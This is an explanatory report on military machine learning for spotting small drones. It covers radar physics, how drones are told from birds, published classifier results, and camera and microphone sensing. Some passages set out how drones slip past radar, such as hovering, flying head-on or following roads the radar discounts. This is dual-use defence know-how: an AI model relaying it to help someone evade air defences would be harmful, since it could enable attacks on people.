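# Military AI for identifying drones and other small, low-flying aircraft, and the decision to shoot

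## Low, slow and small targets, and the steps from detection to engagement

"Low, slow and small" is the air-defence term for objects that fly near the ground, move slowly compared with most military aircraft and reflect little radar energy. Small drones are the main case. Birds, balloons and some light aircraft share enough of these traits that sensors can confuse them with drones. Armed forces increasingly use machine learning, software that learns from examples how to sort signals, to tell these objects apart and to recommend or trigger a response. The software usually runs inside a counter-drone system, which combines sensors, command software, and weapons or jammers to find and stop drones. Mistakes can kill people, because a missed drone may carry explosives and a light aircraft mistaken for a drone may be shot down with people aboard.

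### The objects and their sizes

According to the US Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for front-line units, rotor drones such as the four-rotor quadcopter are cheap, can take off from almost anywhere and can hover, but they are slow and carry small loads. (The Army issued a newer edition in May 2025, according to Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations*.) Fixed-wing drones have to keep moving forward, but they fly faster and longer and carry more. They include one-way attack drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which carry a built-in warhead and fly into the target. The manual treats unmanned balloons as a third type, which can stay up for a long time and lift heavy loads but can barely manoeuvre. Decoys are aircraft meant to draw fire so that the defender spends ammunition on something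 of little value. Light aircraft, unlike all of these, carry a pilot, but the slower ones overlap with fixed-wing drones in speed and height.

NATO sorts drones by maximum take-off weight. *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar* (Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) lists the classes as follows.

| NATO class | Maximum take-off weight | Label |
|---|---|---|
| I(a) | under 0.2 kg | nano |
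| I(b) | 0.2–2 kg | micro |
| I(c) | 2–20 kg | mini |
| I(d) | 20–150 kg | small |
| II | 150–600 kg | tactical |
| III | over 600 kg | medium- or high-altitude, long-endurance |

The labels vary by source. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes a 2009 NATO scheme with micro, mini and small drones but no nano class. An article listed in JAPCC's *Countering Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* sets the upper limit of the mini class at 15 kg.

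The American scheme is more useful for speeds and heights. The first group in the US Army manual covers drones of up to 20 pounds (9 kg) that fly below 100 knots (185 km/h) and normally below 1,200 feet (about 370 metres). The next two groups go up to 55 pounds (25 kg) and 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), and drones in both fly at 101 to 250 knots. The lighter group normally stays below 3,500 feet, while the heavier one can operate up to about 18,000 feet. Many small drones fly much lower and slower than these limits. Ahmad and colleagues describe drones that fly 30 to 150 metres above the ground at less than 10 metres per second (about 19 knots).

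A slow drone can therefore give defenders less warning than a fast jet. A Shahed-136 flies at about 185 km/h, or 51 metres per second. If it flies low enough to stay hidden until it is 7.5 km away, the defender has just under two and a half minutes. A jet at 900 km/h covers the same distance in thirty seconds, but at altitude it is a large target in clear view. A long-range radar that detects it 150 km away gives ten minutes' warning. JAPCC's *Command and Control* notes more generally that defenders will detect some drones late, which sharply cuts the time left to respond.

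Whether the Shahed counts as "small" depends on the definition. At roughly 200 kg, it belongs to NATO's tactical class, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's counter-drone policy classes everything up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) as small. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited institute in Germany, warned that a defence designed only for low, slow and small targets leaves out most military uses of drones (JAPCC, 2021). The heavier attack drones are the ones that defenders have to tell apart from light aircraft.

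### One unknown object: detection, tracking and classification

Armed forces divide air defence into steps in different ways. According to Task & Purpose, a handbook from Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (2026), the US body that coordinates counter-drone work, has four steps: detect, track and identify, defeat, and report. The full sequence has seven steps: detect, track, classify, identify, decide, engage and assess.

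Suppose a radar beside an air base receives a faint echo from an object 6 km away and about 120 metres above the ground. Detection means deciding that the echo is more than noise. Conventional radar software counts an echo only if it exceeds a set strength and comes from something moving faster than a set speed. The speed rule filters out trees and buildings, but it can also filter out a slow drone. Watling and Bronk (2024), in *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute in London, report that when crews lower the speed threshold on a traditional air-defence radar, the display fills with false returns. At this stage, machine learning has made a clearer difference to other sensors than to radar. It picks the sound of a drone out of background noise, and a drone's control signal out of other radio traffic.

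More echoes arrive, and tracking software joins them into one path, called a track. The object is flying straight towards the runway at 20 metres per second, so it will arrive in five minutes. Most trackers predict the next position from a model of how targets move, then look for an echo near the prediction. Engineers set the model's parameters beforehand, rather than having the system learn them from data. The prediction can be wrong if a drone turns or accelerates abruptly. Ahmad and colleagues describe more flexible trackers, but find them either hard to configure or too demanding when the radar is following many objects. A poor track also makes the next step, classification, less reliable, because the classifier takes the object's speed, height and curvature from the track.

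Classification assigns the track to a kind of object: drone, bird, light aircraft or balloon. Machine learning has displaced older software most at this step. The older method applies hand-written rules to a few measurements, so that an object above set values for echo strength, height and speed counts as an aircraft and one below them as a bird. The newer method trains a neural network on radar recordings that people have labelled. The network learns the patterns that distinguish each kind, including the faint traces that spinning rotors leave in an echo, and can return a score for each kind instead of a single label. The object near the air base might score 0.85 for drone, 0.12 for bird and 0.03 across the other kinds. Ahmad and colleagues want the radar to pass on these scores, because the response to a declared drone may be as drastic as closing an airport, and a score of 0.85 gives the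 operator a reason to point a camera at the object first.

A learned classifier depends on good training examples, which are hard to collect. Drones vary in size, design, rotor speed and angle to the radar, so the examples have to cover that variation. Researchers recording bird echoes have to confirm that each one came from a bird, which can mean fitting birds with transmitters or following them with cameras.

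Watling and Bronk propose classifying drones by the task they are performing as well as by type, and much of this could be written as rules. A drone that transmits constantly while it hovers is probably observing. One that transmits constantly while flying a set course at low altitude is probably a piloted attack drone heading for a target it has already found. A fast, straight flight without steady transmission suggests a one-way attack drone on a programmed route. Watling and Bronk would use machine learning to build a library of flight profiles and to match drones to those profiles faster.

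### Kind, allegiance and intent

By now the software has classified the object as a small fixed-wing drone, but it has not established whose drone it is. The US Army manual defines identification as "determining the friendly or hostile characteristics of an unknown detected contact", and notes that both sides may fly the same model. Sources use these terms inconsistently. Under the manual, identification should also yield the make and model, which is really classification, while Watling and Bronk call the sorting of friend from foe "discrimination". Classifying a drone and telling friend from foe need different evidence, since a camera image good enough to settle the exact type may not show who launched the aircraft.

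The manual describes two methods. Positive identification relies on something observed about the aircraft itself, such as its appearance or its reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio exchange by which an aircraft shows that it is friendly. Procedural identification relies on where and when the aircraft flies, so a drone in the agreed corridor, at the agreed height and time, is presumed friendly. Rule-based software handles both well because it only has to check a reply or a position against a list. But for drones this information is often missing, and better classification does not supply it. Watling and Bronk note that most quadcopters and other tactical drones lack the lifting capacity or battery power for an IFF transponder, and that too many separate units launch drones for any central office to track them all.

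Defenders must also judge intent. Schmidt and Haider (2021), in *The Differences Between Unmanned Aircraft, Drones, Cruise Missiles and Hypersonic Vehicles*, define a threat as malevolent intent combined with the ability to act on it. The drone near the air base could belong to a lost hobbyist, in which case it would not be a threat even though it is not a friendly military drone. With crewed aircraft, air defenders have long inferred the mission from the type and flight path. For example, two Russian Su-35 fighters circling at high altitude inside their own airspace are probably on a defensive patrol. Watling and Bronk consider this inference much weaker for drones, because the same airframe can carry a camera on one flight and a warhead on the next. Sensors can't measure intent, so although software can report behaviour that fits an attack, such as a straight run at the runway, a person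 or a rule has to determine whether the drone is a threat.

### Decision, engagement and assessment

The Army manual divides the decision to fire into whether to engage and by what means. The first decision falls under the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when, against what and on whose authority a force may fire. Older command software supports both decisions with formulas, for instance by ranking tracks by how soon each will reach the defended site. Volkov, Oriehov and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Methods for Countering Drone-Based Airborne Threats*, describe AI that re-ranks threats as the situation changes and assigns weapons to them. They distinguish arrangements in which a person takes part in each decision from those in which a person supervises and intervenes only to correct the automation. Their paper, from Ukraine's air force university in Kharkiv, surveys published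 literature and official documents, so it is better evidence of what designers intend than of what fielded systems achieve.

If the base commander decides to act, guns, missiles, nets and lasers can damage or capture the drone. Jamming can disrupt its radio link or satellite navigation, though a jammed drone may still crash into something. The sensors that raised the alarm may not locate the drone precisely enough to aim a weapon. An acoustic sensor, for example, may give only a direction, and a camera with a laser rangefinder then searches along it. Computers have calculated how far ahead of a moving target to aim since long before machine learning. Newer gunsights add image recognition that tracks the drone in the camera image.

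Assessment establishes whether the engagement worked. Under the manual, other sensors and weapons keep tracking the drone in case the first shot missed, and units keep jamming it until it is inoperable. Most of the evidence comes from the tracking software and can mislead, because a track may end when the drone is destroyed or when it drops behind a row of trees. Soldiers then recover the wreckage if it is safe. Studying it helps in designing countermeasures. It also provides a confirmed label for the recordings of the flight, and developers of classifiers are short of recordings with confirmed labels.

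### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a harmless object reported as a threat. Watling and Bronk saw one at a US field exercise in March 2024, when a counter-drone system classified all the personal radios of friendly troops in its area as drones. The system jammed the radios, and the squadron lost its communications. Watling and Bronk do not name the system or say whether it used machine learning. If a system fired a gun or missile instead of jamming, the same kind of error could destroy the misidentified object.

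A false negative is a threat that is missed or reported as harmless. Watling and Bronk give the example of the January 2024 attack on a US base in Jordan, which killed three American soldiers. They say the attackers sent a drone along the path that American drones used to return to the base, and the air defenders assumed it was friendly. By their account, the defenders detected the drone but misidentified it. Watling and Bronk attribute this assumption to people and do not mention software.

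### Why the problem grew

The number of small drones and the relative cost of shooting them down changed first. In August 2023 Watling and Bronk used Ukrainian systems to count 1,000 to 1,300 Russian reconnaissance drones a day over Ukrainian positions. Ukraine had run so low on interceptor missiles that it could no longer routinely fire them at such targets, and Russian strikes deep behind the front increased. Richer forces have also used expensive missiles against cheap drones. Israel fired a Patriot at a small drone in 2017, and late in 2023 a British destroyer in the Red Sea fired missiles of a similar class at Houthi drones. JAPCC had warned in 2021 that large numbers of cheap drones could reverse the economics of air defence. Its overview also noted that many commercial drones can navigate by themselves, without the radio link that jammers target.

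Existing air and missile defences were designed for other targets. According to the US Army manual, they can counter larger drones effectively but have difficulty tracking, identifying and defeating those under 55 pounds. A sensor sensitive enough to find such small drones also detects birds, which then have to be told apart from the drones.

The next problem is that a radar can form more tracks than operators can inspect. Ahmad and colleagues recorded the output of Gamekeeper, a drone-detection radar made by Thales, for 24 hours at each of six sites in Britain and France. Within 7.5 km, and over only a quarter of the horizon, the radar formed between about 6,500 and 11,200 tracks an hour on average, and more than 15,000 at busy times. Several of the researchers work for Thales, but a high count of birds and cars does not make its radar look better. The team had no independent record of what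 each object was, though heights, speeds and locations convinced them that the tracks came from real objects. At a typical site the radar formed about 9,200 tracks an hour. If an operator needed ten seconds with a camera to inspect each one, some 26 operators would have to work without pause. Miske's 2023 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Countering Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems with Advanced Data Analysis and Machine Learning*, starts from the same shortage of cameras and people. Software therefore has to dismiss most tracks before anyone looks at them, and if it dismisses a drone, no operator will inspect it.

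## How radar detects small aircraft and tells drones from birds

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the object's distance, the direction of the antenna beam gives its bearing, and a change in frequency gives its speed towards or away from the radar. Small drones are harder to detect because their echoes are weak and they fly low and slowly.

### Echo strength and range

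Engineers express the strength of an object's echo as its radar cross-section, in square metres. This figure differs from the object's physical size because it also depends on shape, material, the radar's wavelength and the angle of view. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the smallest drones can have cross-sections far below 0.01 square metres, and many birds have similar values.

The echo weakens quickly with distance. Radio waves spread out on the way to the object, so the power reaching it falls with the square of the distance. The echo spreads out in the same way on its return, so the received power falls with the fourth power. At twice the distance, the echo is sixteen times weaker. The maximum range R of a given radar therefore grows only with the fourth root of the radar cross-section σ:

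R₂ / R₁ = (σ₂ / σ₁)^(1/4)

Suppose a crewed aircraft has a radar cross-section of 10 square metres and a small drone has one of 0.01. Detection range varies with the fourth root of the cross-section, so this thousandfold difference reduces the range by a factor of about 5.6. A radar that detects the aircraft at 40 km will detect the drone at about 7 km. To detect the drone at 40 km, the radar would need a thousand times the transmitted power or an equivalent gain in sensitivity. The fourth-root relationship also limits what a designer can gain by reducing a drone's cross-section, since halving it shortens the detection range by only 16%.

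*Radar UAV/Bird Trajectory Feature Classification Based on TCN-Transformer* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Chinese military counter-drone radar detects a target of 0.01 square metres at 2 km or more. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers that distance in 100 seconds.

### The radar horizon

Radio waves travel almost straight, so the curve of the Earth hides low objects. A standard approximation, which allows for slight bending of the waves in the atmosphere, gives the horizon distance d in kilometres for an antenna at height h₁ and a target at height h₂, both in metres:

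d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

For an antenna on a 10-metre mast and a target at 50 metres, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (3.16 + 7.07), or about 42 km. If the target descends to 30 metres, the horizon is about 36 km.

Over the sea, a radar may achieve most of that range. On land, hills, trees and buildings usually block its view at much shorter range. On flat ground, a row of trees 20 metres high and 1 km from the same mast hides a target flying at 50 metres until it comes within about 4 km. A Shahed-136 covers that distance in less than 80 seconds. A taller mast helps against the Shahed, whose echo is strong enough to detect from further away. It helps less against a small quadcopter in open country, because the echo is lost in noise well short of the horizon.

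### Ground clutter and speed filters

The ground, buildings and trees also return echoes, which engineers call clutter, and these can be far stronger than a drone's echo. Radars remove clutter by using the Doppler effect, the change in frequency that motion causes. For an object moving at speed v along the line to the radar, and a radar wavelength λ, the shift is

f = 2v / λ

At a radar wavelength of 3 cm, a drone approaching at 10 metres per second shifts the echo's frequency by about 670 hertz. A Doppler filter discards echoes with a shift close to zero, which removes those from buildings and other stationary objects.

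The filter can also discard drones. A hovering drone has no speed towards the radar, and neither does a drone crossing the radar's line of sight, however fast it flies. Ahmad and colleagues describe drones below 10 metres per second as virtually undetectable to conventional radars, such as the main radars at airports. They also say that a tracker can lose a drone when its Doppler shift is zero and later start a second track for the same aircraft.

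Lowering the minimum speed at which a radar reports objects lets clutter back in, as Watling and Bronk found with traditional air-defence radars. The radar then also picks up cars, which travel at the same speeds as many drones. It can't always tell the two apart by height, because some echoes bounce off the ground on their way back and distort the height measurement. The spinning blades of roof fans and air-conditioning units can also look like drone rotors.

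Watching each object for longer makes slow drones easier to separate from the ground. A rotating antenna illuminates an object only briefly on each turn, whereas a staring radar covers its whole sector all the time. *Bird and micro-drone spectral width and classification* (White, Jahangir and colleagues, 2023) describes work with a staring radar at the University of Birmingham that processes echoes in blocks of 280 milliseconds. A block of that length can at best separate Doppler shifts about 3.6 hertz apart, which at the radar's L-band wavelengths (15 to 30 cm) corresponds to a speed difference of roughly a quarter to half a metre per second. A drone drifting at 1 metre per second can therefore stand out from the ground, but the body of a motionless drone can't.

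### From echo to confidence score

The classifier can start once the radar has a track. *FMCW Radar Micro-Doppler UAV Classification via Compact Depthwise CNN* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes each step for a neural network that identifies which of six models a small drone is. The software first selects the echoes from the drone's distance, one every 0.3 milliseconds. It takes 128 consecutive echoes, spanning about 38 milliseconds, and calculates how much energy lies at each Doppler shift. It then moves forward by one echo and repeats the calculation.

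The results, placed side by side, form an image called a spectrogram, with time on one axis and Doppler shift on the other. A drone's body usually appears as a bright line, with fainter lines from the rotors on either side. Yang and colleagues scale the image to 224 by 224 pixels and derive two more from it, one that suppresses steady echoes, such as those from the body, and one that emphasises changes from moment to moment.

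The network is a convolutional neural network, a type that slides small filters across an image to find patterns. Early layers respond to edges and short lines, and later layers respond to combinations of them. During training, software adjusts about 53,000 numbers inside the network until its answers match the labels on the training images. For each new image the network produces one raw number, z, for each kind of object. A standard formula called softmax turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

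score for kind i = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(z) over all kinds)

Raw outputs of 3.3 for drone, 1.4 for bird and 0 for everything else would give scores of 0.84, 0.13 and 0.03, close to those of the unknown object near the air base. Because the scores must add up to 1, a network with only drone and bird classes divides the whole score between them even when the object is a balloon.

A classifier's confidence score can also change from second to second. Ahmad and colleagues ran three classifiers on the same quadcopter flight, and the confidence of all three rose and fell with the quality of the echo. Radars can steady the result by averaging several scores. When Yang and colleagues averaged each result with the ones just before and after it, the mean F1 score across the six models rose only from 98.35% to 98.60%. (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of reports that were right.)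 A live system would have to wait for the next result or use only past ones.

Those high scores come from easy conditions. The drones were only 8 to 12 metres from the radar, the software read their distance from the file name, and the data included no birds. However, Yang and colleagues avoided a common error by keeping all the images from each recording in the same set, either training or test. When researchers cut a long recording into thousands of images and divide them at random, near-copies of the training images end up in the test and inflate the score.

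### Rotor echoes

The rotor lines in a spectrogram are the best-known evidence for telling drones from birds. A drone's body moves at one speed, but its blades sweep towards and away from the radar many times a second. This motion adds small frequency shifts, called micro-Doppler, on either side of the body's shift.

White and colleagues list the blade radius of the DJI Mavic 3, a quadcopter weighing about 0.9 kg, as 110 mm. *Second-Order Characterization of Micro Doppler Radar Signatures of Drone Swarms* (Westerkam, Damkjær and colleagues, 2025) models a similar drone with rotors turning at 523 radians per second, or about 83 turns per second. The paper uses a blade length of 21 cm, which is probably the width of the whole propeller. With the 110 mm radius, the blade tip moves at 0.11 × 523, or about 58 metres per second.

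| Radar wavelength | Largest shift from the blade tip, in each direction |
|---|---|
| 3 cm | about 3,800 hertz |
| 3.19 mm | about 36,000 hertz |

The shorter wavelength is that of the 94-gigahertz band studied in *Bending-Aware Spectrogram Correlation for W-Band Quadcopter Detection*. At either wavelength, the rotor's echo forms evenly spaced lines because it repeats each time one blade takes the other's place. For a two-bladed rotor at this speed, the lines are about 167 hertz apart. At a wavelength of 3 cm, about 23 lines fit on each side of the body's line.

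A bird's wings beat far more slowly than a drone's rotors turn. In the half-second examples in *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar* (2026), the bird completes four wingbeats, while each kind of drone completes at least 80 rotor cycles. *Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band* (Rahman and Robertson, 2018) measured three drone models and four bird species with radars at 24 and 94 gigahertz, and found that drones and birds produced distinct patterns at both frequencies. A 2020 review, *Detection and Classification of Multirotor Drones in Radar Sensor Networks*, noted that the rotor signal stood out more clearly from the noise at 94 gigahertz. But air and rain weaken such short waves considerably, which is one reason long-range surveillance radars use longer ones.

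The main weakness of rotor echoes is range. Ahmad and colleagues put them 15 to 20 decibels below the echo from the drone's body, which makes them about 32 to 100 times weaker. The fourth-power law converts those ratios into distances. The fourth root of 32 is about 2.4 and the fourth root of 100 is about 3.2, so the rotor echoes vanish at roughly a third to two fifths of the range at which the radar can still detect the body. (This assumes that the radar needs the same signal strength and listening time for both.)

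If a radar detects a drone's body at 5 km, for example, the rotor lines appear only when the drone is 1.6 to 2.1 km away. If the drone approaches at 15 metres per second, the radar tracks it for three to four minutes before detecting its rotors. Small plastic blades and blade guards further reduce the distance at which the rotors can be detected.

How well a radar detects a drone's rotors also depends on the radar's frequency, in ways that are hard to predict. Vovchuk, Torgovitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Drone Carry-on Weight and Wind Flow Assessment via Micro-Doppler Analysis*, hovered a DJI Mini 2 in a chamber that absorbs stray radio waves. The rotor signal was strongest at 7 gigahertz and barely detectable in the X-band, around 10 gigahertz, which many surveillance radars use. Measurements of a single blade had suggested the opposite, because its echo changed more in the X-band than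 at lower frequencies. Even in the chamber, the radar picked up only one spectral line from the rotors instead of a full set.

A visible rotor line can indicate a drone's load as well as its type. Vovchuk and colleagues loaded the same drone with up to 120 grams of sand, which made the rotors turn faster and moved the line from 340 to 430 hertz. A headwind of 3.3 metres per second moved the line as much as 15 to 20 grams of extra load, but it also split the line in two because the front and rear rotors turned at different speeds. The researchers used the gap between the two lines to calculate the wind speed and correct the weight estimate. An operator would like to know whether a drone is carrying anything, but these measurements were of a drone hovering close to the antenna, and a distant one would return a much weaker signal.

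### Fixed-wing drones

The radar signal from a drone's rotors also depends on the viewing angle. A quadcopter's rotors lie roughly flat, so a distant radar on the ground sees them edge-on, and the blade tips move almost directly towards and away from it as they turn. In the model in *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (Rai, Alex and Chattopadhyay, 2026), the Doppler shift from the blades shrinks with the cosine of the drone's elevation angle and disappears when the drone is directly overhead.

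Many fixed-wing drones have a single propeller that faces forwards or backwards. When such a drone flies straight at the radar, the blade tips move across the line of sight and cause almost no Doppler shift, although the echo may still flicker in strength. The Shahed-136's propeller is at the rear, where the body partly hides it from a radar ahead. Micro-Doppler can therefore be weakest when an attack drone heads directly for the radar or something near it. Some electric drones can also glide with the motor off, and jet-powered ones have no propeller.

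Published results for fixed-wing drones are scarce. *Modular Performance Analysis* includes one set, apparently from simulated echoes, in which a classifier had to choose between birds and three kinds of drone. It recognised about 95% of birds when the signal was 20 decibels above the noise, and 99% at 25 decibels. It was only about 63% accurate at telling the drones apart, and it most often confused fixed-wing drones with very small quadcopters. For a defender, that mistake is less serious than taking a drone for a bird. But every simulated drone had a propeller whose echo the classifier could use, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would recognise a fixed-wing drone approaching head-on. Ahmad and colleagues flew a 4 kg fixed-wing drone in their trials but reported only averages across all drone types.

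### Body size and motion

Without rotor lines, a classifier has to rely on the echo from the body and on the track, which provide the object's radar cross-section, speed, acceleration, height and how tightly it turns. Every detected object has a body echo, so this evidence is available at long range when rotor echoes are not. But birds and drones overlap on almost every measure, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that classifiers using motion alone can perform rather poorly.

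White and colleagues tested whether radar can tell drones from birds by the Doppler width of the body echo, which overlaps less between the two. A flapping bird changes shape, which spreads its echo over a range of Doppler shifts, while a rigid drone returns a narrower, steadier echo. They chose two small drones, the 249-gram Mini 2 and the Mavic 3, because the Doppler lines from these drones' rotors are often too faint for an L-band radar to detect. A simple classifier based on body-echo width was right about 83% of the time when each recording contained a single drone or bird. When other birds flew through the same part of the beam, accuracy fell by up to 18 percentage points, close to guessing.

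The same researchers then gave a neural network images that each covered about 5.5 seconds, including some with several objects. The network classified about 89% of the images correctly, with 90.6% accuracy for drones and 86.4% for birds. It therefore labelled about one bird image in seven as a drone.

Two features of the experiment may make the task look easier than it is. The researchers identified the birds by eye from the spectrograms and kept only the clear examples. Nearly all the drones also flew within 2 km of the radar, while the birds were spread across its whole coverage, so the network may have learned to tell them apart partly by signal strength.

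### Long-term flight patterns

A longer track shows how an object flies. Drones on a programmed route often fly straight legs between fixed points, or loops shaped like a racetrack or a hexagon, while birds swoop more often. Ahmad and colleagues also suggest using the history of a site, for example by requiring stronger evidence before the radar reports a drone above a busy road or during bird migration.

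This evidence comes late, because the radar has to follow a weak echo without losing it until a pattern emerges. Some drones never show a pattern, because a person steers them by hand or they fly straight to their target. Birds can also produce the supposed drone patterns, and in the recordings of Tong and colleagues they flew in straight lines and circles. Using a site's history is also risky, because an attacker who knows that the radar discounts echoes above a road can fly a drone along it. Some designers build drones that look or fly like birds.

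### Results on recorded radar tracks

By 2023, several neural networks had separated birds from drones with more than 90% accuracy on radar spectrograms. A review that year by Ahmad and colleagues argued that many such results came from simulated echoes or from real echoes with a strong signal. The researchers offered a harder test, with 25 live trials and about four hours of recordings. The data contained more than 55,000 tracks and seven named drone types, and over half the drone flights were more than 3 km away.

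Their classifier, a set of decision trees (an older kind of machine learning), used both rotor echoes and motion. It correctly identified 98% of the drones at least once, after an average of 9 seconds. In individual radar updates, it labelled the drone correctly 83% of the time, and substantially less often as the signal weakened. It raised 3.4 false alarms an hour. The software was experimental, and the researchers note that the results do not represent the performance of the Gamekeeper radar that made the recordings.

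Later researchers have tried to classify targets sooner and without rotor echoes. Jiang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *LSTM-Transformer Hybrid Network for UAV-Bird Classification Using Radar Track Information*, used 904 bird tracks and 218 drone tracks from a search radar that recorded one point every two seconds. Their network's only inputs were position, speed and radar cross-section. Tong and colleagues classified 9,949 tracks from the Chinese military radar, each from its first five points, and used a camera to confirm what each object was.

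| Experiment | Evidence | Time observed | Drones recognised | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues | rotor echoes and motion | updated every 0.27 s | 83% of updates | 3.4 alarms an hour |
| White and colleagues | spectrogram without clear rotor lines | 5.5 s | 90.6% of images | 13.6% of bird images |
| Jiang and colleagues | track, 5 points | 10 s | 56.0% | 2.67% of birds |
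| Jiang and colleagues | track, 30 points | 60 s | 98.8% | 1.78% of birds |
| Tong and colleagues | track, 5 points | 10 s | 80.0% | 3.15% of birds |

The rows come from different radars, drones and sites, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But the two rows from Jiang and colleagues can be compared directly, and they show that a motion-based classifier misses far fewer drones when it observes them for longer. It missed one drone segment in 84 after a minute, but almost half after ten seconds. A simpler network in the same test identified no drones after ten seconds and still scored 80% accuracy, because four fifths of the tracks were birds.

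Tong and colleagues did better at ten seconds, but their percentages correspond to a test set of 571 birds and only 40 drones. The network found 32 of the drones and classified 18 birds as drones, so 64% of its drone classifications were correct. With so few drones, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. The older machine-learning methods found only 10 to 15 of the same 40 drones, a gap large enough to take seriously despite the small sample.

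The smaller differences in the study are much less certain. Because drone tracks were rare, Tong and colleagues trained a second network to generate artificial ones and added 1,000 of them to the training data. The share of drones found rose from 75% to 80%, or two more drones out of 40. Doubling the observation time to 20 seconds raised the share to 84%, but on a slightly different set of tracks. The classifier needs only about 3 milliseconds per track, so almost all of the original ten-second observation is spent waiting for the antenna to come round. A Shahed-136 would fly about 500 metres in that time.

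Research on using mobile-phone base stations as radars relies more on artificial data. In *AirGuard*, Luo, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a neural network to tell drones from birds using 237,600 generated images. Such a test shows that the network can distinguish simulated birds from simulated drones, but real echoes may contain clutter and behaviour that the simulations leave out. *MIMO OFDM-Enabled ISAC for Low-Altitude Non-Cooperative UAV Surveillance* (2026), a survey, describes how another group addressed this by recording real rotor drones and birds with 5G signals.

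Real recordings from one site don't show whether a classifier will work at another, where the birds, buildings and weather differ. Jiang's and Tong's teams each trained and tested on data from a single radar. The military data are also secret, so other researchers can't repeat the test. Miske studied the problem of changing sites in his 2023 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. He took bird and drone tracks from two training environments and built separate models from each set, some using labelled examples and others grouping the data without labels. He then varied the sampling and the choice of track features to make the models more robust to changes in surroundings. A military unit faces the same problem when it moves its radar to a new base, usually before anyone has recorded and labelled the local birds.

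## What cameras, microphones and radio receivers add

Radar can detect a small drone several kilometres away, but often can't distinguish it from a bird until it is much closer. Other sensors supply evidence that a radar echo lacks. Cameras record an object's light or heat, microphones record its sound, and radio receivers pick up any signals it exchanges with a pilot. All three are passive, meaning they emit nothing an enemy could detect.

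### Cameras and pixel counts

A visible-light camera records reflected light, while a thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off, so it also works at night. Software finds a moving object in the picture, draws a box around it and passes the contents to a neural network, which classifies the object. If the box contains only a few pixels, the network has little information about the object's shape or texture.

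The pixel count depends on the lens and the detector. Consider a thermal camera with 640 pixels across the picture and a 73 mm lens that gives a horizontal field of view of 5.5 degrees. At distance R, the picture covers a width of

2R × tan(2.75°)

| Distance | Width of the picture | Width of one pixel | Pixels across a 0.5 m drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 96 m | 0.15 m | 3.3 |
| 3 km | 288 m | 0.45 m | 1.1 |

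If the drone looked as tall as it is wide, it would fill about 11 pixels at 1 km and just over one at 3 km. A quadcopter seen from the side is flatter, so it fills fewer pixels.

A lens three times as long would put 3.3 pixels across the drone at 3 km, but it would shrink the field of view to about 1.8 degrees. Even at 5.5 degrees, the camera needs about 65 positions to cover the whole horizon, so another sensor usually has to find the drone's direction first. Fog, rain and trees can hide a drone at any magnification.

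### Combining appearance with flight path

A distant object may be only a dot in the image, but its movement is still visible. Luesutthiviboon, de Croon and colleagues (2026) tested how much an object's path helps to tell drones from birds, beyond its appearance, in *Improving visual differentiation of drones and birds in aerial surveillance*. The team, based mainly at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), used the thermal camera from the example above at two former Dutch air bases in 2023. They collected 100 clips of drones and 100 of birds, averaging four seconds each and totalling about 9,000 frames. The ten drone models ranged from a 24 cm racing quadcopter to fixed-wing aircraft with a wingspan of almost 2 metres, and flew up to about 1 km from the camera.

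The researchers compared three classifiers. The first was a small convolutional network that received only the image inside the box, enlarged to 28 by 28 pixels. The second received the object's apparent size, the number of frames so far and four measures of its path: speed, acceleration, rate of turn and tortuosity. Tortuosity is the distance travelled divided by the straight-line distance from start to finish, so a straight flight scores 1. The third used both kinds of input. For each clip, the software added up the frame-by-frame answers, weighted by their confidence scores, to reach one verdict.

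| Classifier | Frames correct | Clips correct |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 68% | 141 of 200 |
| Appearance only | 76% | 159 of 200 |
| Both | 81% | 168 of 200 |

The combined classifier got nine more clips right than the one that used appearance alone. This gain is modest, and the combined classifier's accuracy varied by about five percentage points between test rounds. Adding the flight path helped most when the object looked small and the camera had followed it for longer, raising frame accuracy by up to 22 points. It also corrected some errors on drones that hovered or barely moved across the picture, and on birds that accelerated while turning.

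The extra range is also modest. Luesutthiviboon and colleagues sorted the frames into five groups by the drone's apparent size. One step down in size corresponded to about 25 metres of extra distance for rotor drones and 100 metres for fixed-wing ones. If the path lets the software recognise rotor drones one step smaller, a defender gains little more than a second against one approaching at 20 metres per second.

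It is less certain that the path evidence would work on other footage. In the Dutch clips, the birds turned and accelerated more than the drones, many of which flew straight. The team also tested an older set of 102 clips, in which pilots steered quadcopters by hand and the drones turned and accelerated more than the birds. The combined classifier scored 98% on those clips, against 97% for appearance alone, but the team had retrained it on that set. A classifier trained only on the Dutch clips might treat a hand-flown drone's turns as evidence of a bird.

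The test also left out two difficulties that a live system would face. A person had drawn or checked every box, so the software never had to find the object itself. The team filmed only by day in clear visibility.

### Microphones and engine sounds

A microphone records the changes in air pressure that each rotor blade makes as it passes. These produce a tone, along with overtones at multiples of its frequency. For a small quadcopter the tone is at about 167 hertz, which is also the spacing of the rotor lines in a radar spectrogram. Software turns a piece of sound, often about a second long, into a spectrogram much like the radar's. A classifier then returns a score for "drone", or for a particular type of engine.

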